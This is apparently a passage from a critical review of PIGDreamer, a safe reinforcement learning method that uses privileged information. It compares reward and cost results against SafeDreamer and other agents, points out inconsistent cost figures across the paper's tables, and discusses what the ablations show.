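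A theorem in the paper is meant to show that agents without privileged information underestimate future risks. It doesn't support that claim well, because the proof treats cost like reward, as something the agent maximizes. Suppose a robot has to take one of two corridors, and a block the camera can't show is equally likely to be in either. A robot that knows where the block is expects no collisions, while one that doesn't expects to collide in half of its runs. In this example, privileged information lowers the estimate of the lowest possible cost. The method doesn't depend on the theorem, because its critics learn the cost of the policy's actual behavior.

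### Higher reward at about the same cost

Guard is a set of simulated safety tasks. The table gives averages over three of them, two with a four-legged robot and one with a humanoid. All the agents control cost with a Lagrange multiplier, and all but SafeDreamer use privileged information in training.

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Policy distilled from a privileged teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 |
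| Informed Dreamer | 3.27 | 4.43 |
| Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 |

PIGDreamer earned 136% more reward than SafeDreamer with 28% more training time, but its average cost was slightly higher. On one of the four-legged tasks the cost rose from 0.93 to 2.28, and on the humanoid task it was above 10 for both agents. Training under a cost limit puts little pressure on a policy to reduce cost further once it meets the limit, so better information may increase reward instead. That can't explain the humanoid's cost, which stayed far above the limit of 2 used in the paper's other experiments.

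The distilled policy was the worst of the five. Its teacher acts on the true state, and the student learns to copy the teacher from camera images. In the example with two corridors, the teacher always takes the free one, so a student that can't see which corridor is blocked learns to choose at random. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) analyzes this pitfall and proposes that distillation works when the previous state, the action and the new observation together determine the new state. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found in simulated walking tasks that whether distillation or ordinary reinforcement learning works better depends on how random the hidden dynamics are.

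Huang, Wang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with a cost near zero on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the numbers vary between their tables. PIGDreamer's average cost on the task in which a car drives to a series of targets is 0.43 in one table, 0.93 in another and 4.2 in a third. In the third table, the average over four tasks is 6.0, three times the cost limit.

### What the ablations isolate

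When Huang, Wang and colleagues removed the alignment loss but kept the other uses of privileged information, the agent did only marginally better than one trained without privileged information. Adding the alignment loss brought a large improvement. Apparently better critics alone were not enough, and the policy benefited mainly from using the true state to shape the latent during training. This is indirect evidence that supervising with more than a violation label can improve what a camera latent retains. They measured reward and cost over three runs per task, but didn't probe the latent for the hazards' positions. The alignment loss may also have improved the dynamics, and the wax experiment has the same ambiguity.

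Privileged information did not help on a task in which the robot presses buttons among moving obstacles. To find out why, Huang, Wang and colleagues gave an agent the privileged information at run time as well, and it still did no better. They conclude that this information adds nothing useful on that task. However, the agent may have been limited by its planning or training instead. SafeDreamer's search did poorly on a similar task even with a perfect simulator, which suggests this possibility. Designers can run the same check before they add sensors or labels. If an agent with full access to a signal is no safer, training a camera-only agent to predict that signal is unlikely to help.
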